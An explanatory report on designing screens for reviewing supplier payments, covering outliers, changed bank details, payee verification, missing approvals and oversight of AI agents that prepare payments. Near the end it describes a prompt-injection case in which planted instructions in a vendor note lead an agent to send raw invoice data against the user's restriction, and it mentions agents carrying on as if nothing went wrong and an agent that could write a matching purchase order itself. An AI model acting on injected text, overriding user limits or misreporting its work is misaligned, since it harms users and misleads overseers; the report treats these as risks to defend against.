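Cardoso, Leite and de Aquino (2016), in *A Graph is Worth a Thousand Words*, gave 295 financial analysts a simpler task, finding the minutes in which the most people entered and left a shop. Analysts with column or line graphs did better than those who read the figures in a paragraph. A table gave no statistically clear improvement over the paragraph, but its estimated benefit was only a little smaller than a line graph's, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

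A plain row of columns showing past payments in date order, with the pending one at the end, is the safer default chart. On an ordinary dollar scale, the $480,000 payment would be much taller than the 24 columns before it. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* recommends the box plot, which draws a box around the middle half of the data and marks extreme values separately. But in *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators*, 71% of care-home staff answered both questions about line graphs correctly, compared with 53% for box plots, which they rated as difficult. Payment reviewers may have more practice with figures, so they may find box plots easier.

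Reviewers may not change a bad default view. Baaske (2021), in *The Use of Data Analytic Visualizations to Inform the Audit Risk Assessment*, found that auditors tended to stick with a poorly chosen first chart, identified fewer anomalies and judged the risk to be lower. Supporting documentation that directed their attention to high-risk evidence led them to explore further.

People also seem less inclined to act on a comparison somebody else built. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 173 auditors in the Netherlands. All but a control group saw the same five charts of a client's business. Four fitted the client's growing sales, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as staff numbers and floor space, a possible sign of fraud. Some auditors had first planned the charts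 and drawn one of them, while others were told that a colleague had made them. Further testing was wanted by 54% of the auditors who had planned the charts and 26% of those who had inherited them. When Li and colleagues counted only auditors who would raise the suspicious measures with the client's management or their own manager, the gap was smaller (37% to 21%) and could more easily have been due to chance.

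Payment reviewers almost always rely on comparisons they didn't make themselves. The experiment included a partial remedy, a memo explaining how the colleague had developed the charts. According to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), 34% of the auditors who received the memo wanted more work done, compared with 26% without it. The gain is modest, but a line explaining where a comparison comes from is easy to add.

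For the supplier payment, the screen could combine the ratio, the group and the precedents, with the small chart beside them:

> **$480,000 is nearly eight times the largest earlier payment to this supplier ($62,000).** This comparison covers all 24 payments to the supplier in the past two years, half of which were between $34,000 and $49,000. The company has paid similar amounts to other suppliers ($455,000 and $510,000), both for annual contracts, but it has no annual contract with this supplier on record.

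The score itself can stay behind a link. The last sentence of the example is probably the most useful, because it helps the reviewer test the most likely innocent explanation.

### When the history misleads

The robust score can be very sensitive when the payment history is short. If a supplier's only earlier payments were $40,000, $41,000 and $42,000, an invoice for $50,000 would score 5.6, compared with 0.7 against the 24 payments in the example. If a supplier has charged the same amount every month, the MAD is zero and the formula fails. The company can set a minimum spread for the calculation, and it can compare a new supplier's first payment with other suppliers' first payments. The screen should always show the number of earlier payments, because "eight times the largest of two" is much weaker evidence than "eight times the largest of 24".

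Gradual increases cause the opposite problem. Suppose a supplier starts at $41,000 and raises every invoice by 5%. The twenty-fifth invoice will be for about $132,000, more than three times the first, yet it scores only 1.4 against the previous 24 because the increases have raised the median and widened the spread. The score would be 1.4 at any steady percentage increase. Comparing the invoice with the first 12 payments instead gives 4.2, enough to prompt an investigation. It therefore helps to keep a fixed earlier period, or the contract price, as a second reference. A fraudster can also build up a history of routine-looking activity before misusing an account, which *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* calls account nurturing.

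Past errors can make an unusual payment look normal. Suppose one earlier payment to the supplier had been mistyped as $410,000 and later refunded. The robust score for the new payment would barely change, but its ratio to the largest earlier payment would drop from 7.7 to 1.2, and the screen would appear to show a precedent. Companies should mark payments they have corrected and exclude them from the comparison.

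Reviewers may not fully discount errors that are left on a chart. In *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022) showed participants charts of 18 dots for a tenth of a second, and in one experiment asked them to report any outliers before estimating the trend of the remaining dots. Participants detected outliers reasonably well, but the detected outliers still distorted their estimates unless those outliers were far from the other dots. That experiment had only ten participants, and reviewers can look at a chart for much longer, but the result suggests that noticing an old error doesn't remove its influence.

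Finally, many faulty payments are of ordinary size. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented set of 20 measurements, four of which are wrong because the instrument was badly set. One error, 17.64, stands out among values between 7 and 8, but the other three look like the correct measurements. A thief has good reason to make a fraudulent payment look just as ordinary. If he copies one of the supplier's usual $41,000 invoices and changes only the bank account, the amount scores exactly zero.

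## Showing changed payment details

A fraudulent payment may differ from earlier ones only in its bank account, so the screen also has to compare the account details with those used before and show the reviewer how the change was made.

### Where a wrong account number comes from

Sometimes the cause is a mistake. A clerk mistypes a digit, picks another supplier with a similar name, or copies the details of a closed account from an old invoice.

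Fraud usually starts with a message. In an invoice or mandate scam, the victim intends to pay a genuine supplier, but a criminal persuades them to pay into an account the criminal controls. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) explains that criminals often intercept emails or break into an email account, then write as the supplier to say that its bank details have changed. Criminals who can read a supplier's email can also see what its customers owe and when, so the false invoice can match a real order. In CEO fraud, the message appears to come from a senior person in the victim's organisation and commonly asks for a change of payment details or an urgent payment to a new account.

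British victims lost £41.3 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, across 2,305 cases. Businesses lost £28 million of that, about £23,000 a case, and got back 38% of it, compared with 71% for personal customers. CEO fraud cost another £5.6 million. UK Finance notes that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

American figures cover a broader category, business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account to obtain money. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts 2025 losses at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The total counts only reported losses, so the true figure is probably higher.

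### Two ways to miss a changed account

Malware on a customer's computer can swap the account number after the customer has typed it. Some banks therefore text the customer the payment details they received, along with a one-time code that releases the payment. The customer is meant to check the details before copying the code into the banking page. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of this method on a simulated online bank at the Queensland University of Technology. In some transactions, the text message contained an altered account number. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, 21% of attacks succeeded when five or more digits had changed, and 61% when only one had.

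The detection rates were therefore 79% and 39%. The lower rate is more relevant to typing errors than to theft. A thief would need luck or cunning to get an account number one digit away from the supplier's, as Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) point out in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*. Software can also catch many one-digit errors. For example, an IBAN, the international account number that European banks use, contains two check digits that expose any single mistyped digit. A thief's account number will usually look quite different from the supplier's, but about one in five attacks of that kind still succeeded.

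Alhanahnah and Chadwick repeated the one-digit test on a small scale. Ten master's students each submitted five transfers and confirmed them on a simulated security device, believing they were testing its ease of use. Seven missed the changed digit. Four missed it when the device also read the details aloud, though by then they had practised on the silent version. In an online experiment with changes of various sizes, detection rates were lower, at 12% without speech and 33% with it. Participants earned small sums per task, and only 413 of 2,249 submissions were usable. Alhanahnah and Chadwick suspect that many of those 413 people also approved everything without checking. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how well people can compare numbers, though it may reflect how a clerk hurrying through a queue behaves. The 413 also excluded anyone who had rejected more than one transfer,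 so the data can't show whether speech increased wrongful rejections.

In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) examined what people compare the account number with. They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method as at their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and displayed the fraudulent details on the confirmation page. Many participants checked the payment against that page instead of the invoice, so the details appeared correct. A majority did not verify their payments at all. People with a technical background or experience of several confirmation methods were less likely to fall for the attack.

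A remedy for not looking at the payment details may not help someone who compares them with the wrong source. Reading the number aloud makes people more likely to notice it. Some German banks make customers type the payment details a second time, into a separate device that calculates the release code from them. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank stops the payment. Alhanahnah and Chadwick think this may be preferable to their own talking device, because a customer's mistake blocks the payment instead of releasing it. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) describes a similar scheme. But retyping doesn't protect a clerk who copies the account number from a forged invoice, because the clerk will enter the thief's number both times.

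A reviewer could be deceived in the same way about the $480,000 payment. They may check the new bank details on the screen against the invoice and find that every digit matches. But if a thief wrote both the invoice and the letter announcing the change, the match doesn't show that the details are genuine. Here the invoice itself is false, unlike in Haupert and Gabert's experiment, where the invoice was genuine and the screen was false. The reviewer needs a source that the person asking for the money could not have altered. For an established supplier, the obvious source is the record of the account that received the earlier payments.

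Software should do the digit-by-digit comparison. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) concludes from the Queensland results that people can't reliably verify long strings of digits, and predicts that IBANs will make the task harder. It proposes that the customer's phone photograph the payment on the computer screen, read the text and compare it with the bank's message. The phone produced usable text in 49 of 60 trials. A company's payment system can compare account numbers more easily because it already stores both.

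### Laying out the change

Call the supplier in the running example Arden Tools. The screen for the $480,000 payment could show the old and new details side by side, taking the new ones from the instruction that the bank will execute:

| | Earlier payments | This payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payee name | Arden Tools Ltd | Arden Tools Ltd |
| Bank | Calder Bank | **Merrow Bank** |
| Account number | 4071 8263 | **2295 0417** |
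| Payments so far | 24, the latest 25 days ago | **None** |

> **The company has never paid into this account.**
>
> The accounts-payable agent changed the details nine days ago because of a letter attached to an email. The $480,000 invoice came from the same email address two days later.
>
> Nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier. The phone number in the letter differs from the one the company has had on file for two years.
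>
> [Hold and call the number on file] [Escalate]

Marking individual digits would add little here because every digit of the account number is different. It helps when the numbers are nearly the same, as with 4071 8263 and 4071 8**6**63. The software has to align the two numbers first. If someone leaves out the 1 and enters 4078263, a position-by-position comparison marks the last five places as different. A comparison that allows for missing and extra digits marks only the missing 1, so the reviewer can see that this is probably a typing error and not a new account.

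The left-hand column should show the last account that the company paid without a dispute, which may not be the previous entry in the supplier's record. Otherwise, a thief who gets the record changed twice can make his own first entry appear as the "old" account. The comparison should stay on the screen until the supplier confirms that the money arrived. If it disappeared as soon as someone accepted the new details, a thief could avoid it by waiting a fortnight before sending his invoice, and after one successful theft, that payment would make the next one look routine.

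The history of a change to payment details matters as much as the new account number. The person who asked for the change is often not the one who entered it, so the screen should identify both. "Changed by the accounts-payable agent" is nearly useless if it omits that the agent was acting on an email. The screen should also show dates, because new bank details followed within days by the supplier's largest invoice ever are more suspicious than either event alone.

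*Usable Security Matters*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a bank's email about a change to a retirement account. The email said "You changed your phone number on your account Profile", but didn't identify the account or its holder. Nobody in the household had made the change, and the recipient could only phone the bank and ask.

The payment screen should also show changes to a supplier's phone number or email address. If a thief replaces the phone number first and the bank account a month later, the company's call to confirm the new account will go to the thief.

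None of the account-number experiments tested a display like this one, so they don't show how many more faulty payments it would catch. It should help with both failures because the software, rather than the reviewer, compares the details against a source that predates the change. However, companies do change banks, so a reviewer who expects an innocent explanation can easily think of one.

### Calling the supplier

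Someone has to ask Arden Tools whether it really changed banks, using contact details the paying company had before the request arrived. A reply to the email will reach the thief if he controls the mailbox, and the phone number in the letter is as doubtful as the account number beside it. An incoming call proves little, even if the voice is familiar. The FBI's report for 2025 describes criminals using AI to write convincing emails, clone voices and produce synthetic video. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of over $893 million.

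The caller should ask the supplier to read out its account number rather than read out the new one and ask whether it is right. A busy person may agree to a number they only half heard, but if asked to read out its number, a supplier that hasn't changed banks will give the old one.

The screen should then show who made the call, when, which number they dialled, how long the company had held that number, and who answered. A box marked "verified" could just mean that somebody replied to the thief's email. These details are especially important when an AI agent reports the confirmation, because agents in Zhong and colleagues' file incidents often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

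Suppose a call costs $50 in staff time and would expose any theft. It is then worth making for a $480,000 payment if the chance of theft exceeds about 1 in 10,000, and for a $41,000 payment if the chance exceeds about 1 in 800. A company can reasonably call about every changed account, including those attached to smaller invoices.

Confirmation calls can also fail. Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe criminals who tricked a bank's customer into revealing his telephone account details, got the phone company to divert his calls, and answered the bank's call themselves. For the largest payments, a company could contact two people it already knows at the supplier. It could also send a small, odd amount to the new account and ask one of them how much arrived.

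### Asking the receiving bank

The receiving bank knows whose account it is. Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a service called Verification of Payee, which uses this knowledge. Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* sets out the steps. The payer enters the payee's name and IBAN, and the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank. That bank compares them with its own records and replies immediately, before the payer can authorise the transfer. There are four possible results:

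| Result | What the payer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | The name and the account belong together |
| Close match | The name that the receiving bank holds for the account |
| No match | The money may go to an account that the named payee doesn't hold |
| Verification not possible | The same warning as for "no match", preferably with a reason |

The payer can continue in every case. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) states that the money goes to the account identified by the IBAN, whatever name the customer entered. If a payer goes ahead after a close match or no match and the IBAN was wrong, the bank is not responsible for the misdirected payment.

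The $480,000 payment is in dollars, so this service wouldn't cover it. If Arden Tools invoiced in euros, the company's bank would send "Arden Tools Ltd" and the new IBAN to Merrow Bank, which should reply "no match" if the account is in an unrelated person's name. But businesses may opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, as they often do with suppliers' invoices, so the company might never request it.

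Mismatches are common. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis, reports that 66% of the bank's checks in December and January produced a match, 13% an almost match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. Most of these checks involved consumers or single payments, because most of the bank's corporate clients had not yet adopted the service for their payment files.

Nearly all of those mismatches must involve legitimate payments. Suppose a company also got "no match" for 19% of its reviewed payments, and 2% of those reviewed were faulty, as in the earlier example. Even if every faulty payment produced "no match", about nine in ten "no match" results would be for legitimate payments.

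Name mismatches often have trivial causes. Each receiving bank decides what counts as a match, and the Euro Banking Association gives "ABC Ltd" and "ABC Limited" as names that could fail to match. A company may trade under a name that its bank doesn't hold. The check allows names of 140 characters but the transfer only 70, so software may cut a long name short. When one company collects money for another, the name on the account may differ from the name on the invoice. According to Cazenave and Hollette, payers can get a mismatch even after copying the name from an official bank document. Kirchmann warns in *Verification of Payee*, a post for the Euro Banking Association, that frequent mismatches may lead people to ignore later ones.

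A company could make the result more useful by showing it beside the supplier's earlier results. If the old account always produced a match and the new one doesn't, the reviewer has a good reason to call. If the old account always produced a close match because the supplier uses a trading name, and the new account produces the same registered name, the reviewer has less to worry about.

### When the name matches

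A match can do more harm than a mismatch if it persuades the reviewer to stop checking. In a comment published with Cazenave and Hollette's article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel describes how fraudsters already get around the service. They suggest to the payer that it works better for individuals and ask them to name the company's chief financial officer as the recipient. If the fraudsters have an account in the name they supplied, the bank correctly reports a match. They could also register a company called Arden Tools Services and open an account for it.

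In both cases, the bank has confirmed that a name and an account belong together, but it doesn't know whom the payer owes. The company should therefore take the payee's name from a contract or supplier record that predates the change request. Taking it from the new invoice would repeat the mistake of the customers who checked their payment against the altered confirmation page. The screen should show a changed name as prominently as a changed account number, even when the bank reports a match. Cazenave and Hollette would prefer to match standard identifiers, such as VAT numbers, because they leave less room for interpretation or manipulation than names do.

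### Effects on fraud and on payers

Britain introduced a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, several years earlier. The Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to adopt it in 2019, and its *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) compares those groups with providers that did not offer the service. Between the third quarters of 2020 and 2021, scams of the kinds that the check can affect fell by about 10% in value and 35% in number at the six groups, relative to the other providers. Accidentally misdirected payments from the six groups fell by more than 35% in value and 28% in number in the year to mid-2021, but those figures have no comparison group.

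The gap between 10% and 35% suggests that the check mostly stopped smaller scams, which is discouraging for people who review large payments. Some scams may also have moved to providers without the check, which would prevent no losses but make the check look more effective by widening the difference between the two groups. In 2021, providers without the check handled less than 10% of transactions but accounted for 20–30% of the relevant scams by value, and the regulator believed that fraudsters were moving towards them. It responded by extending the check, which now covers about 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers.

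These effects are much smaller than the forecasts. In 2018 the regulator expected the check to prevent about £150 million of losses a year, a figure the consumer group Which? later called an overestimate. An article published by UK Finance cites a potential 81% fall in reported fraud, based on Dutch data from SurePay, which sells the check. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) finds only "some evidence" that the check has curbed the growth of some scams.

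Invoice and mandate scams have fallen since then. UK Finance counted 4,721 cases in 2020 and 2,305 in 2025, and losses fell by 40%. Cases fell by 63% on personal accounts but only 33% on business accounts. Mandatory reimbursement may have contributed. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) finds that the monthly value of all payment scams was about 21% lower after October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing most victims, than in 2023. However, invoice and mandate cases had already fallen to 3,110 by 2023, and the reimbursement rule doesn't protect larger businesses. Confirmation of Payee probably explains part of the decline, but the figures can't separate its effect from those of better email security, staff training or banks' other fraud controls.

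There is less evidence on what payers do when they see a mismatch. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports a Latvian survey from February 2026 in which 68% of people had noticed the new European check. Half of those said that it had helped to prevent incorrect transfers, and 41% had never encountered a mismatch. These figures rely on people's recollections, and some of the "incorrect transfers" may have been payments with misspelt names that would still have reached the right person.

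Cazenave and Hollette report that the check has had little effect on the number of transfers. About a fifth of checks produced "no match", so most payers who got that result probably corrected the name or went ahead anyway. A company can find out which its own reviewers do by recording each result, the reviewer's next action, and whether the supplier later confirmed the account.

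## Showing missing authorisations and documents

A missing approval is harder to notice than a changed account number. The reviewer can see the changed number on the screen and compare it with the old one, but has to remember that an approval should be there.

### Why people overlook what is missing

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* traces the finding to a 1969 experiment by Jenkins and Sainsbury. They rewarded some pigeons for pecking when an extra feature was present, and others for pecking when it was missing. The first group learned faster.

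In 1980, Newman and colleagues found that people needed many more examples to learn a rule based on a symbol's absence than one based on its presence. They showed participants cards with four symbols each, asked them to guess whether each card was "good", and then gave them the answer. Participants for whom the good cards were those with a triangle needed an average of 17.8 cards to discover the rule, while those for whom the good cards were those without a triangle needed 62.9.

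The effect isn't always so strong. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles, each showing ten groups of symbols on a page. Some groups included a picture of a cat, and students had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted it. They solved 59% of the presence puzzles and 50% of the absence puzzles, and a fifth of them did better on absence. They had unlimited time and could see all ten groups at once, which may have helped. The effect may occur because people only have to recognise something present but have to recall something absent, though Rassin notes that this explanation is untested. If it is right, a screen that lists what should be there would make the reviewer's task easier.

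People also tend to judge from the information they have without allowing for what they lack, a habit known as omission neglect. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 98 business students three favourable statements about a car. Some students then divided 100% of importance between those three features and "all other attributes", and gave the three features 80.8%. Others, who had a list of nine features plus "all other attributes", gave the same three only 34.7% and rated the car less favourably.

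A payment request with an invoice and a director's approval may seem sound for the same reason. Trained payment staff should know more than students about what belongs in the file. In another of the experiments, students who knew a lot about bicycles didn't clearly favour the features they had just read about, but there were only 18 of them.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, studied what happens when a familiar safety sign is missing. The Google researchers showed 1,880 people a page from an unfamiliar online plant shop and asked them to consider whether it was safe to order. Some saw a padlock in the browser's address bar, some saw a different icon, and some saw no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 44% mentioned it, but only 23% and 26% of the other two groups mentioned that it was missing, even though they had been asked to think about safety.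 Among people who saw no icon, 17% of those who mentioned the missing padlock would have continued with the order, compared with 61% of the rest. People who look for padlocks are probably more cautious anyway, so noticing that it was missing may not explain the whole difference.

### What can be missing

Many companies check a supplier's invoice with a three-way match, which compares three documents. The purchase order records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, the receipt records what arrived, and the invoice states what the supplier wants to be paid. Suppose the company orders 100 parts from Arden Tools at $410 each, and the warehouse receives 90. An invoice for $41,000 matches the order, but the receipt shows that the company owes only $36,900.

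Companies usually accept small differences, such as a rounding error or a minor delivery charge. A tolerance of 2% would let through an extra $9,600 on the $480,000 invoice, so a cash limit is also sensible. For services, someone who saw the work has to confirm it, because nothing arrives at the warehouse. A large purchase may also require a contract. None of these documents shows that the bank account is right, so they can all match even when a thief has changed the account on the invoice.

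Approval limits set how much each role can authorise. A department manager might be able to approve $50,000 and a director $500,000. A screen that only counts signatures would accept two department managers for the $480,000 payment, although neither can authorise that much. If an approver is on holiday, the screen should show who is deputising, until when, and up to what amount.

Separation of duties means no one person controls every step of a payment. Different people should change a supplier's bank details, prepare payments to that supplier, and reconcile the accounts afterwards. A thief inside the company then needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake. In the running example, the accounts-payable agent both changed Arden Tools' bank details and prepared the payment, so the company has lost this protection.

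Having one AI agent prepare a payment and another approve it may not restore an independent check, because the same forged letter could mislead both. If a manager tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, the manager has done both jobs, even though the system has recorded two names.

Finally, the agent itself needs permission to act for this purpose and up to this amount. Permission to pay invoices doesn't imply permission to change the account they are paid into.

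### Making the gaps visible

The software should first list the authorisations and documents that the payment requires. It must take this list from the company's rules, because a list of the documents on file will look complete even when some are missing. It should then give each required item a fixed line on the screen, look for it in the company's records, and mark it present, absent or not checked.

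For the $480,000 payment, the screen might show:

> **You can't release this payment yet. The second approval is missing.**

| Required item | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | Present | Operations director, today; limit $500,000 |
| Second approval | **ABSENT** | The finance director or chief executive can give it |
| Purchase order | Present | $480,000, placed by the plant manager six weeks ago |
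| Proof of delivery | **NOT CHECKED** | The warehouse system did not respond at 10:02 |
| Contract | **ABSENT** | Required above $100,000; none on record with Arden Tools |
| Independent change of bank details | **ABSENT** | The accounts-payable agent changed the details and prepared the payment |
| Agent's permission | Present | May prepare supplier payments up to $500,000 until 31 December |

> [Ask the finance director] [Retry the delivery check] [Escalate]

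Missing items need their own mark. In visual search experiments, people find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle as more circles with lines are added. If the screen only ticks the items that are present, a missing approval is like the plain circle, and reviewers may take longer to notice it as the list grows.

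Specific labels may also help. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people are more likely to notice omissions when thinking concretely than when thinking abstractly. "Proof of delivery" is therefore probably a better label than "supporting documents".

The company could instead show a complete earlier request beside the new one. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that students rated a briefly described car lower when they also saw a fuller description of another car. But the earlier payments to Arden Tools were all below $250,000 and needed only one approval, so they would be poor models for the new request.

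### Why "not checked" needs its own status

A check can fail to run because another system is down, a file is unreadable, or the software lacks permission to open a record. If the screen shows only the problems found, a check that never ran looks the same as one that found no problems. Programmers can easily make this mistake, since both checks may return an empty list. Reviewers who trust the software will then take the lack of a warning as evidence that the goods arrived.

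Marking the item "absent" would be safer but still wrong. The warehouse may have a valid delivery record, and if "absent" often turns out to mean "the system was down", reviewers will stop taking it seriously. The two statuses also call for different responses. The reviewer should retry a failed check or phone the warehouse, but should ask the finance director for a missing approval.

An approval marked "present" should also show when the software found it, because the approver can withdraw it afterwards. The payment system should check the approvals again just before it sends the money.

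### What an agent's authorisation record contains

When an AI agent shops for someone, the most important thing to check for is often that person's permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records it in two signed documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and the Payment Mandate covers the payment.

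Whether users approve an exact purchase or only set limits, they give consent on a "Trusted Surface", a screen run by conventional code without a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* attributes this design to the assumption that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

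A reviewer could learn a good deal from these records:

| What the reviewer wants to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, currency and card | Payment Mandate for the exact purchase |
| Goods and seller | Checkout Mandate for the exact purchase |
| Whether the user approved this purchase or only set limits | The signature on the exact mandates; the agent signs them when the user only set limits |
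| The user's limits | Earlier mandates, which can cap the amount and total budget and restrict payees, goods, frequency and dates |
| Second approver, purchase order, proof of delivery | No standard field |

The reviewer shouldn't have to read the raw record, because some of its blank fields have a meaning. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a missing payment date means the payment happens immediately, so the screen should show "today". The record also stores amounts in cents, so $279.99 appears as 27999. Even the documentation is inconsistent about this, since one example gives a spending limit as 100.50 although the definition above it requires a whole number of cents.

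AP2 also distinguishes between a limit that the purchase breaks and one that can't be checked. If the seller or payment company doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as unmet and can return an "unresolved_constraint" error. The purchase can then go back to the user for direct approval. If the mandate doesn't authorise the purchase, the attempt ends with a different error.

A budget is harder to check than a limit on one purchase because someone has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases may fit the budget and a fourth exceed it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework in which the companies handling a payment could consult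 a shared record of what the consumer authorised. Until that record is available, a review screen without access to the earlier purchases should mark the budget "not checked".

Mastercard announced a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a single tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome.

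These schemes mainly serve shoppers, and a company needs more. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which promotes that banking standards group's own protocol, says AP2 doesn't record which policy permitted a payment or who approved the user's instructions. It exaggerates in adding that this leaves no evidence for disputes, since AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence. But its first criticism is fair for a payment like the one to Arden Tools, where the reviewer needs to know each approver's role and limit. AP2 lets organisations define new kinds of limit, so a company could add "two approvals above $250,000". Sellers that didn't recognise the rule would have to refuse the purchase or send it back, so the company would do better to check the rule before the agent reaches the seller.

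### When a missing item should stop the payment

The $480,000 payment is missing its second approval, so the software should impose a hard block (a stop that the reviewer can't override), however good the other evidence is. If the software can't check whether the second approval exists, it should hold the payment until it can.

A missing delivery record is only evidence that a payment may be faulty. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 requests are faulty. Suppose 10 of those have no delivery record, and neither do 98 legitimate ones, because warehouse staff are slow to enter deliveries. About 9% of the payments without a record are faulty. If holding a legitimate payment costs $1,000 and holding a faulty one saves its full amount, holding all 108 is worthwhile if each payment is above about $9,800. For smaller payments, the company could let the reviewer decide after calling the warehouse.

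Strict blocks also encourage workarounds. If the warehouse system is down for two days and every payment needs a delivery record, staff will look for another way to pay urgent bills. Citigroup's $81 trillion error came from such a workaround. A company should decide in advance who can authorise an exception, and show that person the same list of missing items. The requester shouldn't be able to grant the exception, and whoever grants it should have to record a reason.

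### Complete paperwork for a bad payment

Required fields can encourage box-ticking, as critics argue. The nurses mentioned earlier did more than 90% of their required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. A clerk who can't submit a request without an attachment may attach any document to hand. An AI agent with permission to create purchase orders could be worse, because it could write a missing order from the invoice, and the two would match perfectly.

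The software should mark an authorisation or document "present" only if the item appears in a record that the requester can't write to, such as the warehouse's log. It should also show who created the item and when, because an order dated after the invoice needs an explanation.

A genuine item can also reassure people too much. The browser padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, but 51% of participants in the Google study thought it meant the site was safe for entering data. The study cites an early 2021 estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks, which use fake websites or messages to steal information, had the certificates needed for an encrypted connection. A green "documents complete" badge could mislead payment reviewers in the same way, so the screen should show each item's details without an overall badge.

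Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems stop a car from starting. Some people saw six problems plus "all other problems", and others saw only three of the six plus "all other problems". The second group should have added the share of the three missing causes to "all other problems", but they gave more to the causes still on the list. A reviewer with seven items to check may likewise neglect an eighth question, such as whether the company needs to spend $480,000 with Arden Tools at all. The plant manager who placed the order could probably answer that in a short phone call, so the screen should show the manager's number beside the order.

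## Assembling evidence from the agent's earlier steps

An agent's request can have every required approval and document and still be wrong because of something the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

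Every part of that request looks fine. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer could check all three and still release the data that the user had said must not leave. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the user's restriction, the copied rows and the attachment, and the request mentions only the last of these. (If the agent had a standing permission to email the auditor, there would be no request to review.)

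A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the proposed operation itself. Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when it is visible only together with the agent's earlier steps. Two $240,000 invoices that avoid a $250,000 approval rule are one example, since each payment is within the rule. Another is a payment to Arden Tools that relies on a forged letter the agent read nine days earlier.

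An action log, which lists the agent's steps in order, contains the missing facts, but the reviewer has to find them. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 tasks that agents carried out on websites. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, and only 3.1 of those helped trace or verify the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. *Atlas* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing long agent runs, starts from the premise that chronological logs represent complex work poorly.

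### Four screens for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers decide better when software connects the agent's relevant steps for them. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half the requests were legitimate and half violated the user's instructions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some came at the end of 12-step jobs.

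| Screen | What the reviewer saw |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action |
| Exact action | The precise details of the operation, such as the file and recipient |
| Log | The same details, the user's original instructions, and every recorded step in time order |
| Consequence | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect in one statement |

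The first of the four principles behind the consequence screen is to restate the user's intent. The screen opens with the restriction in the user's own words, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. The second is to tie the review to the exact action. The file and recipient come from recorded events and are checked again if they change after approval.

The third principle is to state the combined consequence of the earlier steps and the pending action. Just above the buttons, the invoice screen reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the pending action would transfer that file to the auditor. The reviewer still has to compare this effect with the restriction, because the screen doesn't call it a violation. The fourth principle is to keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the screen labels missing evidence, for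 example by marking a delivery record "not checked".

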